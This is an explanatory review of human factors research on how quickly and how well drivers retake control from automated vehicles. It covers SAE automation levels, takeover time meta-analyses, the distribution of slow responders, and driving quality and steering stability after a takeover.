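# How well drivers take back control after long periods of vehicle automation

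## What does it mean to take over from an automated vehicle?

A takeover is the return of control from a vehicle's automation to a person. Many cars can now steer and hold their speed on their own, but most can do so only under certain conditions. When those conditions end, a person has to drive, and they may have done nothing at the wheel for half an hour. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, measure how quickly drivers retake control, how well they then drive, and how the idle period affected them. These researchers mostly agree on terminology, but they use a few terms in different ways, which affects their measurements.

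### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). Takeovers matter most at Levels 2 and 3. These levels differ from each other, and from Level 4, in whether the driver or the system watches the road and which of them is the fallback, meaning which must act when the automation reaches its limit.

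| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, throughout | The driver, at any moment, with or without a warning | Lane centring combined with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance |
| 3, conditional automation | The automation | The driver, on request | A "traffic jam chauffeur" |
| 4, high automation | The automation | The automation | A local driverless taxi |

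In a chart for users of Level 2 features, SAE (2022) says that they are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. This is true however much the car can do. The new Mercedes system MB.Drive Assist Pro can take a driver through city streets from starting point to destination, but DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes classes it as Level 2, so the driver has to supervise the whole trip.

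At Level 3, the system drives while the human stays available to take over upon request, according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, adds that the driver has no obligation to watch the road or supervise the feature, but that a licensed driver must always be there to resume driving. The driver may therefore be absorbed in a non-driving task, such as reading or watching a film, and still have to take over when asked. Level 3 cars remain rare. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 offerings, citing weak demand, costly hardware and the narrow conditions in which the feature works. Others are continuing, including the Chinese carmaker BYD, which has just obtained a permit to test Level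 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

If nobody responds to its request to take over, a Level 3 car may attempt a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. A Level 4 system must handle the situation itself even if a human fails to respond, according to the older SAE wording reprinted in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, so its design does not rely on a driver taking over. These systems still make mistakes. Walford (2026), in *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, reports that California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways in November after some of them drove into a construction closure.

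A level describes the role that the designers intend for the driver, which may differ from what the driver actually does. SAE states explicitly that somebody who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. The level also depends on which feature is switched on, so one car may run at Level 3 in a traffic jam and at Level 2 when the jam clears. A driver who misses the change will act on the wrong duties.

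### One takeover from start to finish

In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) staged an emergency that included all the usual steps of a takeover. Volunteers in a driving simulator owned by the carmaker Daimler worked on a visual task while the automation followed an SUV along a motorway at 120 km/h. After two easy takeovers and about 26 minutes of automated driving in total, the SUV changed lanes 50 metres short of a broken-down car. Drivers could not steer round the car because a convoy was passing on the left, so they had to brake.

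The takeover began with a signal called the takeover request, in this case a warning sound and a red steering wheel icon. At the same moment, the car started to brake gently by itself. A driver who did nothing would have hit the obstacle 4.9, 5.7 or 6.6 seconds later, depending on how closely the car had been following the SUV. This interval is the time budget. It runs from the request, or from the first sign of the hazard, to the collision or the limit of the system, such as a stretch of road where the lane markings run out.

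A driver taking over first looks up at the road, usually in under a second, then puts their hands on the wheel and right foot on the brake. This second step takes longer if they have to put down a phone or a book. Zeeb and colleagues call the resulting state motor readiness. In their model, the driver starts to understand the situation while still moving their hands and foot into place. The driver notices single elements (a stationary car and a full left lane), combines them into a picture of what is going on, and chooses a response. In this case, the right choice was to brake and stay in lane. The driver then makes the first input by pressing the pedal.

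Takeover time ends at that first input, typically two or three seconds after the request in simulator experiments. Takeover quality is how well the driver controls the car from then until the driving is stable again, including whether they brake hard enough, whether a panicked swerve puts the car into the convoy, and how smoothly they hold lane and speed. A driver can take over quickly but badly. Drivers may also not be fully attentive to the road when they make the first input. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road experiment in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in ordinary manual driving.

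Researchers differ on when takeover time ends. The international standard, ISO 21959, ends it at "the start of manual driving", and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) shows that researchers interpret this phrase in two ways. Some measure to the first physical sign of re-engagement, such as a hand on the wheel or the press of a button. Others measure to a deliberate input, commonly a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way, and Liang and colleagues prefer this definition. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and counted steering, braking or a button press as the end point. This broader definition is more practical for surveying the field, but a driver can press a button before understanding anything, so the resulting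 average mixes somewhat different events.

It can also be unclear when to start timing a takeover. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments in which the request and the visible hazard came at different moments, because nobody could tell which one the driver had responded to. In one of these experiments, the obstacle was in plain view three seconds before the request.

In the Daimler simulator, Zeeb and colleagues sorted 89 drivers into risk groups by how they had divided their glances between the road and the task during the automated drive. The high-risk drivers got their hands and feet into position as fast as everybody else, but they reacted later and more often inappropriately. The researchers conclude that takeover time depends more on thinking than on movement. The study tested one emergency in one simulator, but it is a good reason not to treat a hand on the wheel as proof that a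 driver has taken over.

### Planned handovers, urgent requests and silent failures

A motorway exit is the standard example of a planned handover. The automation works only on the motorway and the exit is on the map, so the driver has time to finish what they are doing before taking the wheel. Depending on the design, either the driver or the system starts the handover. Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran their study on congested Dutch roads with a simulated Level 3 traffic jam system that could only follow the main carriageway, so participants had to watch the navigation display and take control before their exit. Before a tunnel, the system started the handover with a non-urgent request, an orange screen with a chime, and followed it with an urgent red one if the driver did not respond.

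The broken-down car in the Daimler simulator led to an urgent takeover request, in which the automation detects a problem it cannot handle and the driver has only seconds to respond. Liang and colleagues, following Zhang and colleagues, class a time budget of 8 seconds or less as highly urgent and one of 15 seconds or more as not urgent.

In a silent failure, the driver gets no request to take over. *PADA-AD Test*, a paper on a standard way of testing takeovers, describes two forms of silent failure at Level 2. The car may keep heading for an object that its sensors have not detected, or the automation may switch off without warning. Suppose a car with lane centring and cruise control holds its speed towards a stationary lorry. The driver has to notice the lorry, realise that the car is not going to brake, and decide to step in. A request would have removed the first task and most of the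 second. A reaction time measured after a loud chime is therefore a poor guide to how long the same person would need without one.

People also take control unprompted when nothing has failed. The eight participants in the Dutch study received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and they took over another 43 times without being asked, sometimes because the car was leaving gaps that they expected to irritate other road users. But they were professional driving assessors who train examiners, and they kept watching the traffic although the rules of the experiment allowed them to stop, so they were much more likely to notice the gaps than a driver absorbed in a film would be.

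### Situation awareness and the loop

The assessors maintained situation awareness. The generally used definition, which the psychologist Mica Endsley set out in 1995, has three levels: perceiving one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A driver who sees a van in the mirror has reached the first level. The driver reaches the second by realising that the van is closing fast, and the third by expecting it to be alongside in two seconds, so that a lane change now would be a mistake. A driver who looks up from a phone regains the first level almost at once but may still lack the other two.

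The phrase "out of the loop" is older, and vaguer. It appears in a 1972 American patent for automated aircraft control, and writers on driving have used it both for taking one's hands off the wheel and for taking one's mind off the road. A working group of academics and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan set out to fix its meaning, and found that its own members disagreed about what the loop was. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, give the definitions that the group settled on. A driver is in the loop when physically controlling the vehicle and monitoring the situation. A driver who monitors without controlling is on the loop. One who does neither is out of it. (The group also counted as out of the loop a driver who steers by hand with no attention to the traffic, but that is ordinary inattention, and automation has no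 part in it.)

Monitoring in this sense requires the driver both to watch the road and to understand how the situation is likely to develop. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as regions on a continuum, so a driver can be partly out of the loop.

Level 2 automation requires the driver to stay on the loop, while Level 3 allows the driver to be out of it. But a driver's actual state may not match the design. The Dutch assessors stayed on the loop in a car that did not require it, and a driver who reads messages in a Level 2 car is out of the loop when they should be on it.

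Merat and colleagues suggest that researchers can assume a driver was out of the loop if the response to an impending collision is slower or clumsier than in manual driving. Used alone, that test is circular, because being out of the loop is supposed to explain the poor response. They also ask for separate evidence of monitoring, which in practice mostly means tracking the driver's eyes. The claim that a driver responded poorly because they were out of the loop is only as strong as that separate evidence.

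### Readiness and skill

Drivers lose readiness when their awareness or alertness fades during a single automated period. Someone who looks up after watching a film for forty minutes, for example, may need several seconds to make sense of the traffic. Readiness returns within seconds or minutes of driving. A driver who has lost skill, perhaps after leaving all motorway driving to the car for three years, may misjudge gaps when merging even when wide awake and after an hour at the wheel. A longer warning might help the first driver but would do little for the second, who needs to drive more.

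Researchers do not always distinguish a loss of readiness from a loss of skill. Merat and colleagues use "skill decrement" for any impairment in a driver's ability to respond to automation failures after automation is introduced, without specifying a timescale. They also call for more research on how behaviour changes over the longer term. An experiment that lasts one afternoon can reveal a loss of readiness but not a loss of skill, however poorly the participants drive.

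### Simulators, test tracks, roads and hidden drivers

Almost all the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled took place in simulators, because such tests would be too dangerous on public roads. In the Daimler experiment, for example, drivers sat in a real car cabin on a moving platform, inside a dome with the view projected all around them. The researchers switched off the collision avoidance systems and staged an emergency that they did not expect every driver to manage. The drawbacks of a simulator are that participants know a crash will not hurt them, and the traffic includes only what someone has programmed.

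On a test track, the driver sits in a real car and feels real forces. Researchers can still stage a hazard, for instance by having the car in front pull aside to reveal a dummy vehicle, but they have to keep any collision harmless, and there is no ordinary traffic. Public roads provide that traffic, but experimenters there can't stage real danger. They can sound an urgent alarm but cannot place an obstacle in the driver's path. Naturalistic studies, which record people on their everyday trips, capture real emergencies, but only as often as they happen.

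"Wizard of Oz" studies replace the automation with a hidden human, so that people can experience a system that does not exist yet or would be unsafe to try. Bazilinskyy and colleagues seated each participant in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition with a screen that relayed the view through the windscreen, and provided a dummy steering wheel and pedals. A professional driver drove from the front, and an experimenter triggered the takeover requests from a concealed keyboard. Participants "took over" by pressing two buttons, but the professional kept driving. The study could therefore record when people chose to take control and what they thought about as they did so, but not how well they would have driven.

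The setting also seems to affect the results. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road work in which drivers responded faster than in simulators, and Liang and colleagues warn of a substantial gap between the two. Simulator experiments are therefore more useful for identifying what lengthens or shortens a takeover than for predicting how many seconds it will take on a real road.

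## How quickly do drivers respond to a takeover request?

Drivers in experiments take an average of 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request. Zhang and colleagues calculated this figure from 129 experiments, most of them published between 2015 and 2018, in which 4,556 people took over from automation at Level 2 or above. Many experiments reported a mean takeover time for each of several conditions, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. The figure is the average of all 520 means, which range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

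The range is wide partly because participants faced very different situations. In one of the quickest experiments, they had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In the slowest, the request came with a 60-second countdown, and they took 19.8 seconds. An average across such different tasks describes neither well, so the meta-analysis is more useful for showing which conditions lengthen or shorten a takeover.

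### Three ways to compare the experiments

Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. If some drivers hold a tablet and others do not, and everything else in the simulator stays the same, the difference between their mean takeover times is the effect of the tablet. The researchers averaged these differences for each comparison made in at least four experiments, giving a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 100. This method comes closest to isolating causes, but each average includes only 4 to 17 experiments.

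They also correlated all 520 means with 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' average age and the type of warning. This uses far more data, but it can mislead. In experiments that directly compared conditions with and without a takeover request, drivers who got a request were 0.58 seconds faster. But across all conditions, mean takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds), probably because researchers tended to leave out the request when they studied Level 2 systems, whose drivers are supposed to be watching the road already.

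The third method, a mixed-effects model, combines both kinds of evidence. It predicts the natural logarithm of a mean takeover time by adding the contributions of several features and a term for differences specific to each study. Because the model adds logarithms, each contribution multiplies the predicted time. For example, the coefficient for a handheld device is 0.231, and e^0.231 is about 1.26, so holding a device makes a takeover about 26% longer. The model's baseline is an urgent request with a sound, in a Level 3 car with no other traffic to consider, while the driver does a visual task with nothing in their hands. The predicted time is 2.15 seconds in that case and 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device.

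For each feature, the table gives the difference in takeover time found within experiments and, if the model included that feature, the model's estimate. A plus sign means a slower takeover.

| Change in conditions | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | +1.28 s (low instead of high urgency) |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
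| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and no task | +1.19 s* | – |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s* | +0.43 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s* | – |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | – |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | – |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s* | −0.51 s (sound instead of no sound) |

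*Only four or five experiments.

Handheld devices slowed drivers according to all three methods. The model's estimate of 0.56 seconds is smaller, perhaps because its baseline driver is already doing a visual task, so the figure covers only the effect of holding the device. Experiments on phones often combine looking and holding. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a newer meta-analysis of 42 papers, classifies tasks as visual, auditory, motoric or mental. Typing a message is at least three of these at once. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of auditory or mentally demanding tasks on takeover time. They also cite their own experiment, in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and process the request. Zeeb and colleagues had concluded that thinking matters more than movement, but the drivers they compared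 differed in where they had looked, not in what they held.

Six experiments compared younger and older drivers, in some cases about 50 years apart in age, and showed no consistent difference in response time. Liang and colleagues list two experiments with different results. In one, older drivers responded about as fast as younger ones in an emergency. In the other, where drivers were reading and had plenty of time, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group 3.61. Older people react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that many make up for this by driving more cautiously or getting less absorbed in other tasks.

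Drivers responded one second faster on their second takeover, which is a reason to treat the overall average as optimistic. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers came from drivers who had just practised. A driver who gets a takeover request for the first time in months has had no such practice. The experiments compared takeovers within a session or across two drives, so they don't show how long the gain lasts.

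None of the three analyses includes how long the car had been driving itself. Zhang and colleagues expected both this duration and drowsiness to matter, but too many papers did not report the duration. The average of 2.72 seconds therefore cannot show whether a driver responds more slowly after forty minutes of automation than after four. Testing that requires experiments that vary the duration.

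### Why people respond more slowly when they have more time

Drivers respond later when they get an earlier warning. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the psychologist Heikki Summala made in research on ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they have reason to. A driver five seconds from a stationary car has to act at once, but a driver with twenty seconds can check the mirrors and sit up properly before taking the wheel. *Other activities during conditional automation*, a review by the British transport research organisation TRL, found evidence that drivers use all the time they have before taking full control, sometimes to finish the task they were doing.

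*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a thesis by the human factors researcher Alexander Eriksson, describes a case in which drivers took 4.3 seconds on average to respond to a request made 2 seconds before the critical event, so they responded too late. When the request came 30 seconds before, they took 8.7 seconds. They took 6.8 seconds to respond to a later request with the same 30 seconds' notice, but by then they had been through the emergency, which may have made them hurry.

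The effect is less consistent across the experiments that Liang and colleagues list. In one, lengthening the budget from 5 to 7 seconds raised the mean takeover time from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds. In another, the mean barely changed (1.75 and 1.79 seconds) when the budget rose from 4 to 7 seconds, and in a third it fell slightly, from 2.07 to 1.91 seconds, when the budget rose from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds. One team tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and got takeover times of only about 2 to 3 seconds, far shorter than the 19.8 seconds that people took with a 60-second countdown. Perhaps drivers use spare time only when they know they have it, as they do with a countdown. An alarm alone may just seem urgent.

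Part of the effect may come from how researchers calculate the means. If a car will hit an obstacle in 5 seconds, nobody can record a takeover time of 8 seconds. A driver who never reacts has no takeover time, so the published mean excludes that driver. Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes the means too low. The bias is presumably worst when the time budget is shortest, because slow drivers are then most likely to run out of time.

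Average response times are a poor guide to the limits of drivers' ability. Drivers who took 20 seconds with a countdown could probably have taken over much sooner if they had needed to. An average of 2 seconds in an emergency is closer to what drivers can do under pressure, but it includes only those who responded, and half of them may have needed longer.

The same caution applies to data from real cars. Liang and colleagues report that 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers took an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Simulators may make people look slow, but the difference could also arise because the people in those cars were test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and step in. We can infer little from their times about how quickly someone who has been reading a magazine would take over.

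### Handovers without a deadline

Most experiments have studied emergencies, although a driver with a working Level 3 car should more often take over for ordinary reasons, such as a motorway exit. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers take in non-emergencies. Its 26 participants drove a simulated motorway at 70 mph, once while monitoring the automation and once while reading a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to take control or told them that automation was available again. They were told to comply only when they felt safe.

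The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were monitoring and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from 1.98 to 25.75 seconds. The slowest takeover was in the monitoring condition, so reading can't explain the whole range.

These drivers received about a dozen requests in each drive, so lack of practice probably doesn't explain their long response times. A more plausible explanation is that they faced no penalty for waiting. The experiment also provides little evidence about long periods of automation, since the car drove itself for less than a minute at a time.

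Given this range, Eriksson and Stanton argue in the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers should not base the warning time for routine handovers on emergency experiments. A seven-second warning may be enough to avoid a crash, but it could also make people swerve or brake hard on a road where there was no danger. Warning drivers much earlier could prevent this, but Liang and colleagues caution that a driver who gets a request long before there is any visible reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

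The international regulation for Automated Lane Keeping Systems, a type of Level 3 feature, sets a minimum transition period of ten seconds, according to a government letter published by the UK Parliament. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), the largest recent experiment on how quickly drivers respond, tested this rule. Researchers had 97 people each complete eight short drives in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. After two to four minutes of automation, participants got a request and had 30 seconds to take control.

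The drivers took between 3 and 5 seconds on average. Those playing a game on a handheld phone were slowest, at 4.6 seconds in London and 5.3 in Loughborough, roughly 1.5 to 2 seconds slower than people with nothing to do. This difference is broadly in line with the handheld effect in the meta-analysis. Individual times ranged from 0.70 seconds, for someone who had been drinking water, to 24.40 seconds, for someone with a magazine. Even with no task, a few people took as long as 15 seconds.

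Some participants therefore exceeded the ten-second limit, and the Department for Transport report treats this as a reason to doubt that ten seconds is enough. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody had told the participants about the limit and their instructions were to take over once they felt ready and safe. Some of the slower participants might well have responded faster if the car had made clear that they had to take over within ten seconds.

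Some of the fast times are also questionable, because drivers may have saved time by not putting their phones down first. Only 12% of the handheld phone users at UCL fully stopped the game and put the phone away when they took over, compared with 83% at Loughborough. UCL's drivers had a shorter median takeover time (3.7 seconds against 4.4), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two sites recorded takeovers differently (a steering or pedal input at UCL, the words "Ready to drive" at Loughborough).

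### The slow tail

Safety depends more on drivers who respond slowly than on the typical driver. Takeover times cluster at the fast end and spread out at the slow end, because nobody can respond in less than a few tenths of a second but some people take very long. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* treats the individual times in its experiment as log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. This assumption lets researchers estimate how many drivers would miss a given deadline.

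Suppose a group of drivers has a mean takeover time of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and the car gives them 7 seconds, a budget that researchers often use. If the logarithms of their takeover times follow a bell curve, its standard deviation is √ln(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.47, where 0.5 is the ratio of the original standard deviation to the mean. Its centre is ln 3 − 0.47²/2, or about 0.99, which corresponds to a median takeover time of 2.7 seconds. The logarithm of 7 is 1.95, about 2.03 standard deviations above the centre, so roughly 2% of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds.

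If these drivers are holding phones and their mean rises to 4.5 seconds, with the same proportional spread, the centre of the distribution moves to 1.39 on the log scale. The 7-second deadline is then 1.17 standard deviations above the centre, and about 12% of drivers exceed it. A 50% increase in the mean therefore causes nearly six times as many drivers to miss the deadline.

| Mean takeover time | Standard deviation | Drivers slower than 7 s | Drivers slower than 10 s |
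|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.5 s | about 2% | about 0.3% |
| 4.5 s | 2.25 s | about 12% | about 3% |

These inputs are illustrative. The standard deviation of 1.5 seconds is only coincidentally close to the 1.45 seconds that Zhang and colleagues report beside their average of 2.72 seconds. Their figure measures how much the 520 means differ from each other, not how much individual drivers differ within an experiment.

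A spread of half the mean is still realistic. The standard deviations between drivers that Liang and colleagues list range from about a quarter to three-fifths of the mean. Indirect support comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the mean was 1.123 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both. A log-normal distribution with a spread of half the mean would give a ratio of 1.12. They also found that the mean and the standard deviation rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so it is reasonable to let the spread grow with the mean. In the Department for Transport study, the spread was sometimes wider, ranging from about half the mean to almost nine-tenths of it.

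The calculation may overestimate how many drivers respond late, because it assumes that they would take just as long whatever the deadline, when some would hurry if they saw a hazard. But it also assumes that response times follow a smooth curve and that everyone responds eventually. That leaves out anyone who has fallen asleep, so the true number of late drivers could be higher. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from such extreme cases, and they decline to derive a safe time budget from their data.

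A driver who makes the first input just before the deadline is also too late, because steering round an obstacle or braking to a stop takes time. Liang and colleagues therefore define the time budget as the takeover time plus a buffer. Across ten experiments with a recommended budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65. A driver who needed 7 seconds to respond would have less than 2 seconds left. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers needed a buffer of at least 4 seconds to keep collisions within the researchers' limit. If the same were true with a budget of 8.65 seconds, anyone who took longer than 4.65 seconds to respond would be at risk, including about 12% of the faster illustrative group and 38% of the slower one.

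## How well do they drive once they have control?

Researchers have studied takeover quality less than takeover time, partly because good driving is harder to define than a fast response. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 107 papers on takeovers in detail and found that 21 had no objective measure of takeover quality.

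### What counts as a good takeover

The 71 experiments that Cao and colleagues kept for their review used dozens of measures. These are the main kinds:

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came to hitting the obstacle | Danger to anyone else |
| Peak deceleration or acceleration | How violently the driver braked or swerved | Whether the situation called for it |
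| Variation in lane position | How much the car wandered | A steady course in the wrong part of the lane |
| Mirror and shoulder checks | Whether the driver looked before changing lanes | Whether the driver took in what was there |
| Crashes | The outcome that matters most | Near misses and good luck |
| Time to stabilise | How long the driving took to settle | Whether the driver could have avoided a hazard in the meantime |

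Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's closing speed. A car doing 120 km/h covers about 33 metres a second, so it has 3 seconds when it is 100 metres from a stationary lorry. Researchers usually report the lowest value between the takeover request and the end of the manoeuvre. A driver who immediately swerves into the next lane without looking will score well on this measure.

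Peak acceleration matters because braking and steering both use the tyres' limited grip. The combined acceleration is √(a² + b²), where a is the acceleration along the road and b the acceleration across it. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² therefore demands 6.4 m/s² from the tyres, and the car becomes unstable as this total nears the limit of their grip. But hard braking was the right response in the emergency that Zeeb and colleagues staged, and this measure would have counted it as worse driving. Mole, Lappi and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Getting back into the loop* about short, sharp swerves, which may be perfectly safe.

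They also warn against equating smooth steering with good steering. A driver who makes few corrections looks smooth, but the car may drift a long way between corrections. They therefore recommend looking at the car's movement on the road as well as the driver's steering.

Researchers have no standard way to calculate these measures. Cao and colleagues list ten different definitions of the moment when a takeover happens, with thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering and from 0.036% to 10% of brake pedal travel. Studies also define time to collision and variation in lane position differently. If one team reports that its drivers wandered by 20 centimetres and another reports 30, the second group may have driven worse, or the second team may have started measuring at a different moment.

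### Five seconds' notice or seven

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds in a BMW simulator. Participants spent about 14 minutes in an automated car on a three-lane motorway, with a visual task on a screen to distract them. Then the car in front swerved aside, revealing an accident in their lane, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. The middle lane was empty, so they could brake or change lanes. A separate group drove the route manually and met the same accident with no warning sound.

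| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking input after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering input after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over waited 1 to 1.4 seconds longer before acting than those given 5 seconds, which still left them more time for the manoeuvre. The drivers given 5 seconds generally drove worse. More of them braked, and three made unnecessary full stops or swerved on to the hard shoulder. They also checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less. Only a minority in either group checked the blind spot, so drivers in both groups could have collided with a car there.

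The evidence that the shorter budget made drivers more abrupt is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference in peak acceleration between the two groups, of 15 and 13 drivers, was far from statistically significant (p = 0.419). At both budgets, however, forces were two to three times as high after automation as in manual driving, a statistically significant difference.

Gold and colleagues also compared the 7-second automated group with the manual drivers who had only 5 seconds. The automated group had more time left after their first input but still generated about twice the acceleration. They conclude that 2 extra seconds do not fully make up for having been out of the loop, but the manual group had only five people.

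### How long the steering takes to settle

An often-quoted figure for regaining stable control, 35 to 40 seconds, comes from a simulator study at the University of Leeds. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed how 37 people drove on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off after six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. The researchers then tracked the first minute of manual driving in five-second steps.

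Drivers made few steering corrections for the first 10 seconds. They made many more over the next 10 to 15 seconds, and the number levelled off after about 35 to 40 seconds. The car's position in the lane varied very little at first and then much more between 10 and 15 seconds. Anyone who had measured only the first 10 seconds would have concluded that these people were driving very well, when they had probably not yet begun to steer properly.

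The 40-second figure measures how long steering takes to settle, not how long a driver needs to avoid a crash, because nothing dangerous happened in the minute that Merat and colleagues analysed. They gave no criterion for "stable" and did not compare the minute with uninterrupted manual driving. All the participants had already taken part in two studies of automation in the same simulator, so newcomers might take longer.

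*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports a much shorter time, based on an explicit criterion. It combines two simulator experiments in which 58 people made 704 takeovers on a city route, each time after playing a puzzle game on a phone. The researchers counted a measure as stable from the first time window that did not differ significantly from any later one. By this test, steering stabilized 8 seconds after the takeover and speed after 8 to 10 seconds.

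However, their last window began only 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not have detected the slower settling that the Leeds team described. Missing data can also make a driver look stable sooner under their criterion. Heart rate changed overall across the two-second windows, but no window differed significantly from the next, perhaps because the wristband often failed to record a usable pulse. With five-second windows, heart rate began to fall only after 8 seconds. Skin conductance, a measure of arousal related to sweating, had not settled by the end. Gruden and colleagues suspect that drivers who look steady may still be tense enough to react badly to a second surprise.

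Other studies' estimates of how long drivers take to stabilise vary widely. Gruden and colleagues cite three experiments in which drivers said "stable" when they felt fully able to drive, after averages of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. They also cite one in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) cite a study without hazards in which drivers on German motorways had settled within 5 seconds. These studies differ in road, traffic, task and definition of stable driving, so a single stabilisation time would mean little.

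Gruden and colleagues argue that the time budget should cover both how long a driver takes to respond and how long they then take to settle. If a driver takes 3 seconds to respond and 8 to settle, the budget would have to be 11 seconds, well above the 6 or so that experimenters typically allow. This is a demanding standard, since a driver can brake for an obstacle before their steering has become smooth. It makes more sense where the driver has to merge or steer through roadworks straight after the takeover.

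### Why steering may suffer after a break

On a bend, a driver looks at a point on the road one or two seconds ahead, turns the wheel as much as experience has taught them to for that view, sees where the car goes, and adjusts. Mole and colleagues call this the perceptual-motor loop. Drivers can look away for a second or two without steering much worse, but automation may break the loop for many minutes, during which the driver may still watch the road but no longer steers.

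Mole and colleagues expect this to affect calibration, the match between what drivers see and how far they turn the wheel. How far they should turn it depends on speed, the grip of the road and the car. A driver might hand over control at low speed on a dry road and take it back at high speed in the rain. They may know the road is wet and slow down, but they will still steer as they did before handing over control.

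When the car steers itself, drivers also look further ahead and spend less time looking at the stretch of road they normally use to steer, so they may need a moment to coordinate gaze and steering again. In one experiment that Mole and colleagues describe, drivers who had just regained the steering swerved round obstacles more aggressively than manual drivers. Both groups had looked at the obstacle at about the same time, so seeing it early did not ensure smooth steering. Either poor calibration or disrupted gaze could explain the result, and nobody has yet separated the two.

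The most direct test of calibration used a real car. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles* (2016), Russell, Harbott and colleagues had people take over repeatedly for a lane change, then altered the steering. A heavier wheel had little effect, but more sensitive steering led drivers to overshoot their first big movement and then correct the error, as Harbott explains in Popular Science's *New study*. The researchers had told drivers about the change, but drivers still needed up to ten attempts, each with about 15 seconds of steering, to steer as smoothly as before. They then found it hard to go back to the original setting.

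An ordinary car does not change its steering ratio while the driver reads, so these results apply to everyday takeovers only by analogy with changes in speed or grip. Harbott cautioned, in an account published by Stanford Bio-X, that the team had tested one specific kind of handover. Watching the road may not keep a driver calibrated either, to judge by the finding that Mole, Markkula and Giles (2019) put in their title, *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*. (Optic flow is the streaming of the scene past a moving observer.)

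How long the match lasts without any steering is still unknown. If the account is right, drivers lose readiness rather than skill, because a few minutes at the wheel should restore what they lost.

### Aftereffects on a test track

Pipkorn and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, use "automation aftereffects" to mean the effects of a period of automation on driving after the takeover. They suspected that earlier experiments had exaggerated these effects. In most of those experiments, as in the BMW simulator, the takeover request and the hazard appeared at the same time. Manual drivers already had their hands on the wheel, but drivers using automation had to put them there first, and some of the difference in driving might have come from this delay.

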